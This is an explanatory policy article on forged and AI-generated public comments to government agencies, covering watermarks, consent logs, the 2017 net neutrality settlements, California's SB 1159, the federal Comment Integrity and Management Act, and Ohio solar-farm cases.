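Google announced in 2024 that it had built a text watermark, SynthID-Text, into its Gemini models. OpenAI had also developed one but held it back that year, partly because people could defeat it by rewording the text with another model, and partly because it might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. The EU's AI Act also requires machine-readable marks on generated text. None of these measures prevents someone from running an open model on their own computer without a watermark.

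A missing mark therefore doesn't prove that a letter was written without AI. Marks would mostly survive in letters from people who had no reason to remove them, such as a tenant who asked a chatbot to tidy her English.

### Who sent it and who paid

Officials in Southern California already know that CiviClick delivered the emails about gas heaters. According to the Sierra Club, it is still unclear who funded the campaigns there and in the Bay Area, whose identities they used without consent, and whether they broke California law. A watermark would not answer any of these questions.

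Sender records could show who is behind a mass mailing and whether the people named in it agreed to take part. A regulator might require any company that delivers more than 1,000 letters to register and to name its client with each batch. US mobile carriers already make businesses register before they send text messages in bulk, and political advertisements have to state who paid for them. The company would also keep a consent log recording, for each letter, who agreed to it, what wording they saw, when they agreed and how to reach them. Federal rules already make telemarketers keep records of consent.

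The company can keep the log and give the agency only a fingerprint of it on the day it delivers the letters. Changing any entry after that would change the fingerprint. If doubts arise, an independent auditor can pick 200 entries at random and contact the people listed.

A dishonest contractor can forge a log as easily as a letter, so the log is only useful if someone checks it. By the earlier estimate, checking 200 letters costs about $3,000, less than 0.1% of the $4.2 million the broadband industry spent in 2017. According to Insurance Journal, nearly every company hired to recruit supporters had made up the supporters' responses. Thirty phone calls would have revealed this before the comments reached the FCC.

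Registration wouldn't catch someone who avoids the platforms, as the student who submitted 7.7 million comments did. A firm could also split 20,000 letters among 21 shell companies to stay under the limit. And the named client may be a front. Bay Area board members could not have learned from the name Common Sense Coalition, for example, that oil companies belonged to the business group backing it. A useful rule would have to require disclosure of who funded the campaign, as well as the client named on the contract.

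Sender records also don't reduce the reading. A registered company with 20,000 willing clients could still deliver 20,000 long letters that all differ.

### Privacy and the right to organise

Two Californian groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed SB 1159 because it invited officials to decide whether a commenter had used AI. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes their objections. Oakland Privacy noted that people may comment at local meetings under an alias, and argued that officials could not accurately judge where comments came from without invading commenters' privacy. The First Amendment Coalition feared that a city could declare someone an AI and leave their comment out of the record.

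These are good objections to content tests, but they apply much less to consent logs. A log covers only people who signed through a company that already had their names, so someone who writes to the agency directly can stay anonymous.

The log does create a list of people and their political views, which someone could leak or a hostile official could demand. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court protected a civil rights group's membership list because exposure had led to reprisals against members. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it struck down California's requirement that charities report their major donors to the state.

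A rule requiring disclosure of who paid for a letter campaign is more likely to survive in court than one requiring disclosure of a group's donors. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules for paid lobbying of Congress, including through an "artificially stimulated letter campaign". Getting such a rule through Congress is harder. In 2007 the Senate voted 55–43 to drop a proposal that would have made firms report paid campaigns to stir up the public, after advocacy groups on the left and right objected. A high reporting threshold would spare small groups, and requiring companies to delete their logs after a year or two would limit the damage from a leak.

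### What the 2017 contractors paid

Without such records, officials have to investigate before they can punish anyone. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, settled with six firms over the net neutrality comments, three in 2021 and three in 2023. The table combines the payments listed by Insurance Journal with Fluent's $3.7 million share of the 2021 total (Shepardson, 2021).

| Firm | Fake comments in the docket | Payment | Per comment |
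|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 4.8 million | $3.7 million | 77 cents |
| Opt-Intelligence and React2Media | about 580,000 | about $700,000 | about $1.20 |
| LCX | 1.5 million | $500,000 | 33 cents |
| Ifficient, a middleman | over 840,000 | $85,000 | 10 cents |
| Lead ID | 1.5 million | $30,000 | 2 cents |

Together the firms paid just over $5 million, which is more than the industry spent on the campaign. But they had also worked on other campaigns. LCX alone made up responses used for about 900,000 more comments to the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal bureau that oversees offshore drilling, which lowers its payment to about 21 cents a comment. The settlements come to about 37 cents a message across the roughly 13.5 million fake comments, letters and signatures that James's office described. For a forger who expected a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected penalty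 would be about four cents a message.

The payments also include disgorgement, the return of money the firms had earned, so the punitive part was smaller than the totals suggest. The 2021 agreements required changes in how the firms run advocacy campaigns. Fluent said the changes would have "little impact" on its service to clients because it had already made most of them. The investigation may have prompted those changes before the settlement, or the settlement may have required little.

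The clients paid no penalty because James's office found no evidence that they had direct knowledge of the fraud. If clients are liable only for fraud they know about, they have a reason not to check for it.

Clients can also have far more at stake than any of these sums. Comcast, one of the companies behind the 2017 campaign, had revenue of about $84.5 billion that year, or $4.2 million roughly every 26 minutes. Under the Southern California heater rules, a manufacturer that sold 10,000 gas furnaces beyond its target would have owed $5 million, about as much as the six contractors paid in total. Nobody has shown that a manufacturer funded the emails, but a business in that position could treat a contractor's fine as a minor expense.

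Making clients liable for each forged letter would change this. At $10 a letter, 8.5 million forgeries would cost $85 million. The same penalty could ruin a small charity whose contractor had cheated it, so clients that can prove they tested a random sample before the letters went out should pay much less.

### Impersonation laws

Forging a letter in a real person's name may already be a crime. California's penal code bans impersonating a real person online in order to harm or defraud someone, with a fine of up to $1,000 and up to a year in jail. That law may apply to the letter sent in Anthony Clewis's name in the Bay Area, if a prosecutor can identify the sender and prove their intent. It doesn't cover letters from invented people. The federal ban on knowingly making false statements to the government might cover them, but only in comments to federal agencies. It carries up to five years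 in prison.

California also has a law against bots that pose as people, but according to the Assembly committee it covers only attempts to sell something or influence a vote in an election. It therefore doesn't cover a fake comment on an air-quality rule.

### California's new law

The governor signed SB 1159 on September 30, 2026, after the Assembly passed it 74–0. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), bans knowingly using AI to "falsely represent that a natural person" contacted a government agency. It sets no penalty of its own and doesn't apply to forgeries made without AI. CiviClick denies using AI, and if that is true, the ban would not have covered the heater emails even if every one had been forged.

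The law lets agencies use the developers' verification tools to check for AI. According to the Assembly committee's description, those tools don't cover text, which is the form most public comments take. The law also specifies that AI systems are not "persons" entitled to comment or request records. The committee noted that no agency had treated an AI system as a person, so the effect of this provision was unclear.

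The most useful part may be a limit on volume. People can use AI for their own dealings with an agency if the amount is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". This could stop one resident from using software to object to every building project in a county. But it is unclear whether ordinary participation includes a journalist using AI to send the same records request to many agencies, a case the First Amendment Coalition had raised.

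### The federal bill and Ohio

A bill in Congress, the Comment Integrity and Management Act, would require federal agencies to verify, "to the greatest extent possible", that a human submitted each electronic comment. The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026) also requires labels on mass comments and a published policy on computer-generated ones. It contains no penalties. It also does not require agencies to check whether the named person agreed to the comment or who paid for it, so someone hired to paste in forged letters by hand would pass verification.

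The labels would also go on the wrong letters, because the bill defines a mass comment as part of an organised submission of identical or "substantively identical" comments from different signatories. If 100,000 union members send the same letter, each copy gets a label, but a forged letter that resembles no other does not. Still, the bill calls mass comments "a vital part of the regulatory process" and leaves agencies' duty to consider them unchanged.

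The bill's definition of a computer-generated comment is more sensible than a watermark test, because it depends on whether software produced most of the substance. A farmer who explains her drainage problem to a chatbot has supplied the substance herself. But an official who sees only the finished letter can't tell who supplied it, and the bill gives the Government Accountability Office two years to recommend how to identify computer-generated comments.

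An earlier version passed the House in May 2024, according to the office of its sponsor, Rep. Clay Higgins. The House used a fast procedure that needs a two-thirds majority. This time the Oversight Committee approved the bill 24–19 on July 22, 2026, and Legis1 found that the vote split entirely along party lines. In the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), Higgins says he changed the text to meet Democrats' concerns. The bill doesn't appear to have reached the House floor since, and it will lapse if it isn't enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Even if it passed in December, agencies would have until mid-2028 to update their websites.

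Ohio has a clearer need for such a law than most states. Kowalski, a reporter for Canary Media, described a planned solar farm in Morrow County costing about $98 million. An executive at the developer reviewed the comments filed with the state's power siting board and found at least 34 people who had apparently given false names or falsely claimed to live in the county. In March, Kowalski (2026) reported that Ohio had blocked a big solar farm despite apparently fake comments. The timing suggests it was the same project, since the board expected to rule by March 19, but that doesn't mean the comments decided the outcome.

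A bill that the Ohio House passed in June would let a public body ask a county judge to decide whether one person's volume of records requests is harassing or obstructive, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Ohio House Passes Bill to Address Frivolous Public Records Requests* (2026). That may help staff who are overwhelmed by a requester they can name, but it wouldn't address comments from people who don't exist.

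### What attribution would require

To punish whoever paid for a forged letter, investigators have to trace it back through the company that delivered it, the contractor that supplied the name and any middlemen. Each step requires records, such as submission times, internet addresses, contracts and invoices. A prosecutor can demand these from a private company, but may not be able to compel a contractor abroad to provide them.

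James's office had the powers but still took more than three years after the FCC's vote to publish its findings. The second group of settlements came two years later, too late for any penalty to change how the FCC had treated the comments.

An agency that made consent logs a condition of bulk delivery could check signatures before making its decision. As soon as a batch arrived, it could request a sample of entries without a subpoena and contact the people named. If the company couldn't produce the entries, or the people denied signing, the agency could leave the batch out of its count, still read it for arguments, and give the prosecutor the names of the company and its client.
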